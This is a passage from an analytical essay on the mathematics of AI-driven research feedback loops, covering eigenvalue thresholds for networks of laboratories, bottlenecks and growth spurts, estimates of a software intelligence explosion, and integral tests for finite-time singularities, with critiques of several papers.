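Income here can mean a country's output or the revenue of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the company version of the loop already operates, and say it could accelerate AI without a large effect on the wider economy. They add that laboratories fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue. For a laboratory, y would therefore include any extra money that investors put in because its models have improved. The company version also assumes that the company can buy more chips without pushing up their price, which is more plausible for one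 laboratory than for a whole industry expanding at once.

### Two laboratories that amplify only together

Loops can also run between laboratories. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and that a lead in either one produces half as large a lead in the other in the next round, because people publish results and change jobs. Then

next lead of the first = 0.6 × its own lead + 0.5 × the other's lead

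and the same holds with the laboratories exchanged. If both start one per cent ahead of their reference trajectories, each is 1.1 per cent ahead after one round and 1.21 per cent after two. Each laboratory alone would lose its lead, but together they enlarge it.

The factor 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the network. We can find the corresponding factor for any network by writing the feedback strengths in a square table, with a row for each receiver and a column for each source, and repeatedly multiplying the leads by the table. After enough rounds, all the leads grow or shrink by the same factor, whatever their starting sizes. When no entry in the table is negative, this factor is the largest eigenvalue, also called the spectral radius.

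In the first few rounds, a laboratory's gain can shrink before it grows. If only the first laboratory starts one per cent above its baseline, its gain falls to 0.6 per cent after one round and doesn't pass one per cent again until the eighth. By the third round, both laboratories are about 0.67 per cent above their baselines. Amplification across a network therefore doesn't mean that the laboratory that made the discovery keeps its advantage over its rival.

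Two laboratories that are each below the threshold on their own can amplify together only if each learns from the other. If the second learned from the first but gave nothing back, the eigenvalue would be 0.6. The pair amplifies if the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the laboratories' shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-feedbacks multiply to 0.25 and the shortfalls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair amplifies. If the flow were 1.0 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the product would be only 0.1, and the leads would die out.

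Burtsev sets up the general case for any number of research actors, which may be laboratories, companies or countries. Each entry of his reproduction matrix is the gain that one actor receives from another, divided by the receiver's own frontier hardening:

K_ij = g_ij/σ_i

Here i is the receiver and j is the source. Small leads die out when the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Burtsev states the result for feedback without delay. The theory of positive delay systems that Briat set out extends it to constant delays, because help from another actor always enters with a positive sign.

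### Automation outside software

The network may also link kinds of research instead of laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Each sector has diminishing returns to ideas, as in Jones's model.

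Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for super-exponential growth, which is that the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop through income must together outweigh the diminishing returns. They express this as a matrix test. Each entry of the matrix is the percentage by which one stock accumulates faster when another stock is one per cent larger, and acceleration sustains itself when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. Their three-channel condition applies this test to five stocks, namely algorithmic efficiency, data and the three kinds of computing power. In the invented example above, the eigenvalue is 1.06 and the three-channel total is 1.075. The two values can differ, but whenever one is above 1, so is the other.

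World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how automation creates new feedback loops. Without automation, output pays for new machines and buildings, which produce more output, but diminishing returns limit this loop to steady growth. Once AI can do research, investment also increases the supply of "AI labour". The same AI researchers can work on better AI and on more efficient computing hardware, and progress in either field may help the other.

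If software research is already close to the threshold, a small amount of automation outside software can push the combined system past it. Suppose that software research has a reproduction number of 0.96 on its own, and that a one per cent lead in hardware produces a one per cent lead in software in the next round. If AI does no hardware research, a lead in software produces no lead in hardware, and the network's eigenvalue stays at 0.96. If AI does a little hardware research, so that a one per cent lead in either field produces a 0.05 per cent lead in hardware, the eigenvalue rises to 1.01, just above the threshold of 1. If software had started at 0.8, the same change would have raised the eigenvalue only to about 0.86. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the working paper.

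Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation takes this automation as given and doesn't forecast when AI will be able to do all software research. Its result is also more sensitive to the chosen numbers than that of the eigenvalue test, because the timing of a singularity depends on how fast each loop runs as well as on whether the network is above the threshold.

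### Burtsev's three research networks

Burtsev simulated three networks to separate the effects of strong internal feedback, open exchange and heavy spending. All three approach the same fixed frontier. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, halfway to that frontier. He places artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher standard on the same tasks, four fifths of the way. He assumed both positions and all the network settings.

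- **Closed laboratories** have strong feedback inside each organisation and little exchange. The leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold, and the other two start below it.
- **The open ecosystem** has three actors, all below the threshold individually, with strong exchange among them.
- **Global competition** has blocs that also start below the threshold individually. Exchange between the leading blocs, though uneven, raises the eigenvalue of the network to about 1.15.

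The table shows how many years after 2026 the first actor in each network reaches each level. An effort of 1 equals the research effort in the single-developer case from which Burtsev built the networks.

| Scenario | Effort | Feedback delay | AGI | ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer | 1.0 | 0.5 years | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
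| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Burtsev set the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any AI feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. ASI would then follow 72 years later. A different baseline would move every date in the table, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the dates.

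The scenarios are hard to compare because effort, delay and the pattern of exchange all change at once. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI in less than half the time that the closed laboratories take. Its lower effort and longer delay would both slow it down, so its advantage must come from its stronger feedback network. Its advantage over global competition is harder to interpret because the open ecosystem's feedback also returns in half the time. Global competition reaches AGI first despite having the longest delay, which fits its greater effort, but the scenarios don't show how much of this early lead comes from effort and how much from its network.

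### Why competition can add speed without strengthening feedback

A race between laboratories usually brings in more staff and more chips. In Burtsev's minimal model, such outside effort does not change a network's threshold, just as it does not change a single laboratory's, even if one actor speeds up more than the others. Capability would pass through the same levels, only faster. Twenty per cent more effort would shorten the wait for AGI without feedback from 24 years to 20, and for ASI from 96 years to 80.

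Competition can also speed up progress while weakening the feedback between laboratories. Suppose the two laboratories in the earlier example start to compete. They double their research effort but publish less, so the cross-feedback falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Progress is at first twice as fast, but the eigenvalue drops from 1.1 to 0.9, so small leads now die out.

The effect could also be the opposite. Burtsev notes that rivalry may lead laboratories to delegate more research to AI or to release successors sooner. Delegating more could strengthen the feedback, while releasing successors sooner would only shorten the delay.

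Extra money strengthens the economic loops only if it arrives because the models have improved. If a government doubles a laboratory's budget once, for reasons unrelated to what its models can do, the laboratory has more chips at every level of capability. But a one per cent improvement in its models still raises its income by the same percentage as before, so the elasticity y is unchanged. If investors give more each time the models improve, y is higher and the economic loops are stronger. The strength of the feedback therefore cannot be inferred from total spending on AI, though the response of spending to better models would be evidence of it.

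### What the eigenvalue leaves out

Like R, the eigenvalue measures the strength of feedback, not its speed. A loop through better code may complete a cycle in weeks, while a loop through income takes longer because companies must first sell products, raise money and build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, which is one reason they leave them out when comparing the model with data. For a decision about the next year or two, the eigenvalue of the fast loops alone may be more useful than that of the whole economy.

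The test also assumes that elasticities stay at today's values. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the core loop, while further automation could strengthen it. Davidson and colleagues find that growth is still explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, so the outcome depends on both the initial values of the matrix entries and how they change.

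## What can end amplification once it has begun?

Amplification lasts only while recursive gain exceeds frontier hardening. It can end because discoveries run out and research becomes harder, or because a shortage of chips, data or human judgement reduces how much AI helps. Progress can continue long after either of these has stopped small gains from growing.

### A frontier that hardens without limit

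On Burtsev's finite frontier, hardening is σ = β/(X − x), so it rises past every level as x approaches the limit X. If the recursive gain g stays below some fixed value, R = g/σ must then fall to zero. It passes 1 on the way down, at the point where

X − x = β/g

When β is 2 and g is 6, amplification ends a third of a unit short of the frontier. Doubling g to 12 halves that gap to a sixth of a unit. Stronger feedback lets amplification continue closer to the frontier, but it always ends before reaching it unless AI's help also grows without limit.

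Burtsev simulated a single developer with four strengths of feedback to see what such an episode might look like. He set today's capability at x = 0 and the frontier at X = 1, which puts AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, as in his network scenarios. If the whole distance were a millionfold gain in capability, AGI would be a thousandfold gain and ASI about 63,000-fold, but the results in the table below don't depend on this total.

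The four scenarios differ only in the potential gain, a. In all four, closure starts at one half and rises towards 1 as capability grows, the feedback delay is half a year, and β is 2. Burtsev says that no direct estimates constrain a, β or the rise in closure, and that he chose them to produce different kinds of behaviour. The times, in years after 2026, are therefore illustrations and not forecasts.

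| Scenario | a | Highest R | AGI | ASI | Interval | Enlargement of a small gap while R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 | none |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 | none |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 | 1.02 times |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 times |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 | about 2,800 times |

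The crossing times are Burtsev's. The values for the highest R and for the enlargement are calculated here from his formulas, with the delay set to zero for the enlargement. The logarithm of the total enlargement is the sum of g − σ over all the levels where g − σ is positive. When a is 6, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 at x = 0.67. Over that range, g adds up to 3.58 and σ to 2.19. The difference is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, so the gap becomes four times as wide.

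In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only between x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, and a small gap widens by just 2 per cent, but feedback still brings AGI forward by 11 years. In the version without a delay, progress never runs faster than it did at the start, so the feedback brings AGI forward by preventing a slowdown. At the AGI level, progress still runs at 91 per cent of its starting speed, compared with 25 per cent without feedback. Even in the smooth scenario, where there is no amplification, feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years.

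The figure of 2,800 for the rapid transition depends heavily on assuming no delay before improvements help research. Without a delay, the developer would reach AGI in 2.9 years and ASI about five days later. With Burtsev's half-year delay, going from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years, at an average of about 16 times the starting speed. If one path runs a fixed time ahead of another, its lead in capability is proportional to speed, with or without a delay. With the half-year delay, the lead between AGI and ASI would therefore be about 16 times as wide as at the start, rather than thousands of times.

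All the paths stay below the same frontier, X. Once R falls below 1, the gap between two neighbouring paths narrows again, and it vanishes as both approach X. Stronger feedback changes how soon capability gets near X but doesn't change X itself.

### What a new paradigm would do

The frontier X is specific to a research paradigm, meaning a particular family of architectures and training methods, and a new paradigm could move it. In the scenario with a at 6, closure is nearly complete when x reaches 0.8, so g is about 6, while hardening σ is 10 and R is 0.6. If a breakthrough then moves X from 1 to 1.5, σ drops to about 2.9 and R jumps to 2.1. Under Burtsev's formula, research also immediately becomes about five times as productive, because much more of the new frontier is unexplored. Amplification resumes and lasts until x is about 1.17.

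Capability could therefore grow in several episodes, each ending when researchers exhaust a paradigm, so Burtsev warns against treating X as a final limit.

A frontier that moved outwards continuously could keep a single episode going. Hardening depends only on the distance X − x, so it stays constant if X moves as fast as x. But x speeds up while R is above 1, so the frontier would have to speed up too, and a steady stream of new ideas would eventually fall behind. In Burtsev's model, breakthroughs come from outside the loop, and the model does not determine how often they occur.

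### Bottlenecks weaken the help from AI

The recursive gain can fall even if plenty remains to be discovered. Research needs several inputs at once, and some are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the others. If AI agents write experimental code ten times as fast but have no more chips to run the experiments on, most of the extra code can't be run until chips are free.

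Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs that might run short. AI may help with only some parts of research, leaving people to judge what is worth trying. Experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, the inference compute discussed in the previous section. A shortage of any of these inputs lowers the elasticity of research speed to AI capability, and so lowers the total elasticity E.

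*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two of these shortages. It divides AI research into many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In its calibration, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the maximum is about 370 times. This limit depends only on the tasks that still require humans, so more efficient AI cannot raise it.

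Automating more tasks doesn't help for long either if the supply of AI labour is fixed. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run AI researchers equal in output to its human staff. Even if AI can do every task, total research is only twice what the humans produced, because the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. Sustained acceleration requires both automation and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the rate. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is slower in 80 per cent of his simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs. His model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute.

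Training compute can be a bottleneck if better algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. They draw on research by Gundlach and co-authors, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales. But they also suggest that this may not be a fixed property of algorithms, because laboratories have been scaling up and so have looked for methods that work at scale. If laboratories stopped getting more chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

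A shortage of data may also end amplification. Chen and colleagues report a theoretical result by Zenil that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it keeps receiving outside information or gains the ability to construct symbolic models. Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage would matter in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, but also work by Ho and colleagues suggesting that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from a given amount of data. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering training data as a one-time gain, but think AI might help produce the data and practice environments used later in training.

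### Growth spurts

AI will probably help more with some parts of AI development than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", periods of self-sustaining acceleration that end when the parts AI doesn't improve become the main limit on progress.

Suppose that building an AI system takes two necessary processes and that their computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, the total efficiency A satisfies

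1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose A1 and A2 both start at 2, so that A is 1 and each process accounts for half the cost, and AI improves only the second process. A tenfold improvement in A2 raises A to 1.82, and a hundredfold improvement raises it to 1.98. A can never exceed 2, the value of A1, however much A2 improves, because the cost of the first process does not fall.

The acceleration ends well before A reaches that limit. Let u be the percentage rise in total efficiency from a one per cent rise in A2. It starts at 0.5 and falls as the second process becomes a smaller share of the cost. Total efficiency accelerates only if

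d + k × c × u + (percentage change in u per one per cent rise in A2) > 1

The first two terms are the direct effect and the loop through AI, now weakened by u. The last term is negative here because a smaller share of each further improvement to A2 reaches the total.

Let d be 0.4 and k × c be 3, which would be very strong feedback if AI improved everything. At the start the sum is 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.4, so total efficiency accelerates. When A2 has risen from 2 to 3, u is 0.4 and the sum is 1. Total efficiency then stops accelerating, having risen by only 20 per cent. Work on the second process keeps accelerating until A2 reaches 8, so anyone who tracked only the tasks that AI does well would see acceleration long after it had ended for total efficiency.

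Amplification may also end because the process being improved has little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a chip. If these already use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, their efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes many more.

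One early experiment fits this pattern. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents at an optimisation task. Its test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each one per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. They interpret this as a sign that agents soon use up the easy improvements. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it shows that such spurts can happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

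### Narrow acceleration without broad acceleration

A loop can also keep accelerating while mattering less and less outside AI research. It needs only narrow capabilities, and whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term to the condition for acceleration. Broad capability accelerates only if

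E + (percentage change in the pass-through per one per cent rise in A) > 1

The pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capability from a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency, and E counts only loops that run through narrow capability. The extra term is called a "superelasticity" because it measures how an elasticity itself changes. If E is 1.2 and the pass-through stays constant, both kinds of capability accelerate. If the pass-through instead falls by 0.3 per cent for every one per cent rise in A, the sum of E and the superelasticity is 0.9. Algorithms then improve at a rising rate while the growth of broad capability slows.

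Amplification could end if AI surpassed people at well-defined optimisation problems but lacked the data to do the same in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues, who divide work into these two kinds, call the division a strong simplification. They expect an acceleration in optimisation to also reach mathematics and much of software, and they say gains may spill over into messier work, for instance if a narrow system discovers how to learn from far fewer examples.

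A falling pass-through would also weaken the economic loops. Income depends mainly on broad capability, so an acceleration confined to AI research would bring in less money to buy more chips.

### Power and hardware can hold back deployment

Burtsev treats physical infrastructure as a separate limit, because a laboratory may know how to build a system but lack the chips, electricity or cooling to run it. For illustration, he assumes that running ASI takes 100 times as much computing power as running AGI, and that available computing power grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year. He applies these assumptions to the weak scenario, in which software takes 11.8 years to go from AGI to ASI.

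If infrastructure can supply eight times what AGI needs when the software reaches that level, it remains sufficient through ASI. If it can supply only twice what AGI needs, ASI is delayed because infrastructure must grow another fiftyfold, which takes almost 16 years. If it can supply only three quarters of what AGI needs, both AGI and ASI are delayed.

His growth rate is slow by recent standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply it by fifty in a little over three years. But construction may not keep up that pace. They report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

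In this part of Burtsev's model, the shortage limits what people can deploy but leaves R unchanged at any given capability. In practice, the two effects are hard to separate, because a system that nobody can afford to run can't do much research. A binding physical limit would therefore probably lower closure as well.

### How large could a bounded episode be?

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Their model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

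They measure feedback by the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since AI does all the research in this model, r is the same ratio as R, and progress accelerates when it is above 1. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Burtsev's R falls in the same way once closure is complete. In both models, acceleration therefore ends after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, where r is the ratio's starting value.

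For each uncertain quantity they chose a range and ran the model on random draws.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Starting value of r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in powers of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The distance is the least certain of these. They guess that the first fully automated AI researchers will take 100 to 1,000,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of the brain's biological constraints. The total would exceed the largest gain in training efficiency they could find, which was about a hundredfold over three years.

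Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year or less, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. The ten-year estimate rises to 32 per cent in a variant where AI's contribution builds up gradually before full automation, though that variant also assumes higher returns and more distant limits.

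The 60 per cent is not the probability that small gains amplify, because the model can produce three years of progress in one year without any acceleration. It attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so making three years of progress in one year from software alone requires software to advance at six times its recent pace. The middle value for the initial speed-up is eight, which is enough. With r starting at 1.2, acceleration ends after a sixth of the distance, or roughly a 70-fold gain in efficiency, and the pace by then would be less than a third faster than at the start. In this typical case, most of the speed comes from the one-off effect of automation. Ten years of progress in one year usually needs a long stretch of acceleration as well.

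The model assumes fairly mild bottlenecks, in which a hundredfold increase in AI labour, with no extra computing power for experiments, still multiplies research input by ten, and this can continue indefinitely. If labour and experiments were stronger complements, research would hit a ceiling like the one in the two-process example. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this possibility among the strongest objections to such an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu's data on the question are inconclusive. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven explosion would yield more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, software alone would deliver about a year of AI progress at the recent pace and then stall.

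Sceptics have good reason to say that some limit will end the process, but growth can still be large and fast before it reaches that limit, as the logistic equation with a ceiling at 20 showed. Ord adds that if the plateau is many powers of ten above the starting point, a model of explosive growth may describe only a short period and still cover most of the rise in capability.

A bottleneck can also be temporary, so a long plateau could end abruptly. In the two-process example, suppose that AI has already improved the second process a hundredfold, so that total efficiency is stuck at 1.98. If someone then makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total jumps to 18. Most of the earlier work on the second process, which had produced almost no visible benefit, becomes useful at once.

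Acceleration can continue even if a bottleneck never disappears. In Tadepalli's model, humans always have to do some of the tasks, but their share can shrink indefinitely. Raising AI's share from 90 to 99 per cent increases the maximum research output from about 370 times the human level to about 134,000 times. Progress keeps accelerating if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI labour becomes efficient enough to make use of the higher limit.

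Amplification can also end because a remedy comes too late. The economic loops are slow, so a shortage of chips could end an episode even if the income from better AI would eventually pay for more chips.

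## What further assumptions does unbounded growth need?

If each AI system builds a better one, capability rises at every step but can still stay below a fixed limit. In the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, each gain is half the previous one, and capability never reaches 2. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any limit, although it takes 12,367 steps to pass 10. An argument for unbounded growth therefore needs a premise about how fast the gains shrink.

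### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

One such premise is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, from *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. If a machine with intelligence 1 can design one with intelligence 1.5, the new machine is 50 per cent more intelligent, so its own best design should also be 50 per cent better, with intelligence 2.25. At this rate, the tenth successor has an intelligence of about 58. The halving series breaks the premise at its second step, where it reaches only 1.75 instead of 2.25.

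The premise constrains the size of each step but not how long it takes. If the first successor takes a year to build and each later one takes twice as long as the last, the tenth arrives after 1,023 years. Capability still eventually passes every level, but its growth is slower than linear. An intelligence explosion therefore needs a separate assumption about how long the steps take.

Chalmers argues for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. That distance is large but finite, so his conclusion does not require unlimited growth. For growth to be unlimited, the premise, or a weaker one that is still sufficient, would have to hold at every level above that too. He supports the premise by noting that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. A comparison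 between two humans is weak evidence about machines far beyond either of them.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He objects to its growth assumptions because good ideas become harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, physical resources are limited, and intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

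The limit on physical resources is the most direct objection to unbounded growth, and it is hard to answer. The other objections mainly concern speed. In Jones's model of research, for example, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, but it never stops. Ord cautions that this result comes from the model's power-law form, and that more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. A defender of unbounded growth therefore can't rely on Jones's equation to show that there is no ceiling.

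The objection about computing power depends partly on the scale used to measure capability. If a chess program gains a fixed number of Elo points each time its computing power doubles, its score grows only as the logarithm of computing power, but it can still exceed any given level. Bottlenecks may produce a permanent plateau, or they may recede as AI takes over more of the work.

Someone who believes only that growth will be unbounded can accept that ideas get harder to find and that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. Thorstad criticizes the claim that growth will be both unbounded and fast, and anyone defending that claim has to show that feedback outweighs these obstacles over many orders of magnitude.

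### From growth without limit to lasting acceleration

Unbounded growth requires less than proportionality. When the speed of progress depends smoothly on present capability alone, it only has to stay above zero at every finite level, which Ord calls the positivity condition. The halving series fails this condition even though every gain in it is positive. Each gain is half the remaining distance to 2, so the gain at level 2 would be zero.

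Lasting acceleration requires the total elasticity E to stay above 1 along the whole path. The growth rate then keeps rising, so capability grows at least exponentially. Surprisingly, it need not grow faster than every exponential. An example is

A' = 2A − 1

starting from A = 1. The growth rate, A'/A, is 2 − 1/A, which rises forever but never reaches 2. E is above 1 at every level, yet capability never overtakes the ordinary exponential exp(2t). For super-exponential growth, the growth rate itself has to pass every finite level.

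Both conditions take outside inputs as fixed. If human labour, money or computing power from outside the loop declines, even feedback that always amplifies may not keep capability growing. So a third assumption is that outside inputs don't shrink too fast.

### How fast can outside inputs shrink?

Let the outside input start at 1 and decay exponentially at rate c, while feedback multiplies the speed of progress by exp(gx):

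x' = exp(−ct) × exp(gx), starting from x = 0

There is no frontier hardening here, so any positive g amplifies small gaps. Dividing both sides by exp(gx) and adding up over time gives

(1 − exp(−gx))/g = (1 − exp(−ct))/c

The right side is the total outside input so far. The left side approaches 1/g as x goes to infinity, so capability becomes infinite when the total input reaches 1/g. With c = 1, the total input over all time is 1.

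- **If g = 0.5**, infinite capability would take a total input of 2, which never arrives. Log capability levels off at about 1.39, a fourfold gain in A.
- **If g = 1**, the required total is exactly 1, which the supply approaches but never reaches. The solution is x = t, so A grows exponentially forever.
- **If g = 2**, the required total is 0.5. The supply reaches it at t = 0.69, and capability becomes infinite.

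With g at 0.5, a small initial gap in x eventually doubles, even though progress slows from the start. The gap no longer follows the speed of progress, because that speed depends on the date as well as on capability. Feedback raises the final level, since without it A would have grown only 2.7-fold.

If the input declines more slowly, as 1/(1 + t), it still goes to zero, but its total over time has no limit, so any positive g produces a singularity. With g at 0.5, the singularity comes at t = 6.4, when the input has dropped to 14 per cent of its starting value. If hardening outweighs feedback, there is no singularity, and capability grows without bound only if the total outside input does.

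Human-made training data is an outside input that may decline. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, developers improve data quality by drawing on human work, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Above human level no such work exists, so AI has to produce the better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, and points out that reinforcement learning can already yield data of superhuman quality. In the equation, the outside input would fall, but AI would replace part of it from inside the loop. Whether that is enough depends on how widely AI can produce such data, and success in some domains doesn't show that it can do so in all of them.

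### A test for infinite capability at a finite date

When outside inputs are constant, a single integral decides whether a model has a finite-time singularity. Let f(A) now be the speed at which A itself rises. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the present level A₀ gives the date at which capability becomes infinite:

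t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f is positive throughout, there is a singularity at t*. If the integral is infinite, each level is reached later than the one below it, and there is no date by which all of them have been reached. Ord calls convergence of the integral the blow-up condition.

Suppose capability A grows at the rate f(A) = A^1.1, starting from A = 1 at t = 0. The integral of 1/f(A) from 1 to infinity is 1/0.1 = 10, so capability becomes infinite at t = 10. The path is A = (1 − t/10)^(−10), which reaches 1,024 at t = 5 and ten billion at t = 9.

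If f(A) = A × log(A), the equation for log capability is the earlier x' = x, which has no singularity. The integral grows as log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but without limit.

Yet the elasticity of A × log(A) is 1 + 1/log(A), which is always above 1. It is also above 1.1, the constant elasticity of A^1.1, until A reaches about 22,000. A path without a singularity can also be far higher than a path with one for most of the time before the singularity. If both start from A = 2.72, the A^1.1 path is at about 8,500 when t is 5, while the A × log(A) path has passed 10^64. The A^1.1 path overtakes it only just before becoming infinite at t = 9.05.

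An elasticity that stays above 1 by some fixed margin, however small, guarantees a singularity in a model of this kind. If the margin shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks. With f(A) = A × log(A)², the elasticity is 1 + 2/log(A), which also falls towards 1, but the integral converges, so the model still has a singularity.

E doesn't have to be above 1 throughout, either. Suppose A' = √A until capability reaches a million, where the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 1.1 with no jump in speed. The first stretch takes 1,998 units of time and the rest takes 10,000, so capability becomes infinite after about 12,000 units. A long stretch of decelerating growth only postpones the blow-up, which is why Ord calls the blow-up condition a global property of f.

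Economists often restrict f to powers of A, which excludes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Setting f(A) = A × log(A) gives growth of this kind. Ord suggests that it might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A × log(A). He concedes that this is a narrow case, which any depletion of easy ideas could upset.

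### Limits on power and bandwidth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to connect the integral test to quantities that a data centre can meter. They assume that electrical power, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth for moving data in and out each limit how much useful processing a facility can do. The tightest of the three sets the rate, and the speed of progress can't exceed

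Φ(A) × processing rate

where Φ describes how much capability a unit of processing yields at level A. Their theorems against a singularity are sound. If the processing rate stays finite at every date and the integral of 1/Φ from the present level to infinity diverges, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date.

A limit on power is not enough by itself to rule out a runaway, though, because the theorem also requires a restriction on Φ. With the processing rate fixed at 1 and Φ(A) = A^1.1, capability still becomes infinite at t = 10. Better algorithms get more out of the same processing, which is the mechanism behind a software intelligence explosion. The claim in the framework's highlights that hard limits "alone" can rule out a runaway therefore holds only if returns to better algorithms are already modest.

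Several other results need repair:

- **The condition for a singularity.** The first theorem requires the speed to be at least a multiple of A^p, with p above 1, once capability passes a threshold. It infers a singularity even if capability starts below that threshold. But nothing in the theorem makes capability reach the threshold, and a system that stays at its starting level forever satisfies the stated condition. The formula for the latest possible date also goes wrong. With p = 2, a multiple of 1, a start at 1 and a threshold at 2, it gives −0.5. The result becomes correct if capability starts at or above the threshold, or if another assumption ensures that it gets there.
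- **The guarantee of bounded capability.** A later theorem infers that capability stays bounded if its speed has a finite upper limit. Growth at a constant speed of 1 is a counterexample. A speed limit prevents a singularity but doesn't prevent capability from passing every level.
- **The case of runaway investment.** One case study lets capital become infinite at a finite date and concludes that capability avoids a singularity if its own elasticity is at most 1. The study's own equations imply the opposite. A simple version is A' = A/(1 − t), whose solution is A = 1/(1 − t). The elasticity is exactly 1, but capability becomes infinite at t = 1 because the outside input does.

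Jafari and colleagues define capability by how far a system's losses, or error scores, have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If that minimum is correct, capability on their scale has a ceiling, whatever the feedback does. For example, a system whose losses are now twice the minimum on every task could gain at most log 2, or 0.69. The theorems therefore also need an open-ended measure of capability to be of interest.

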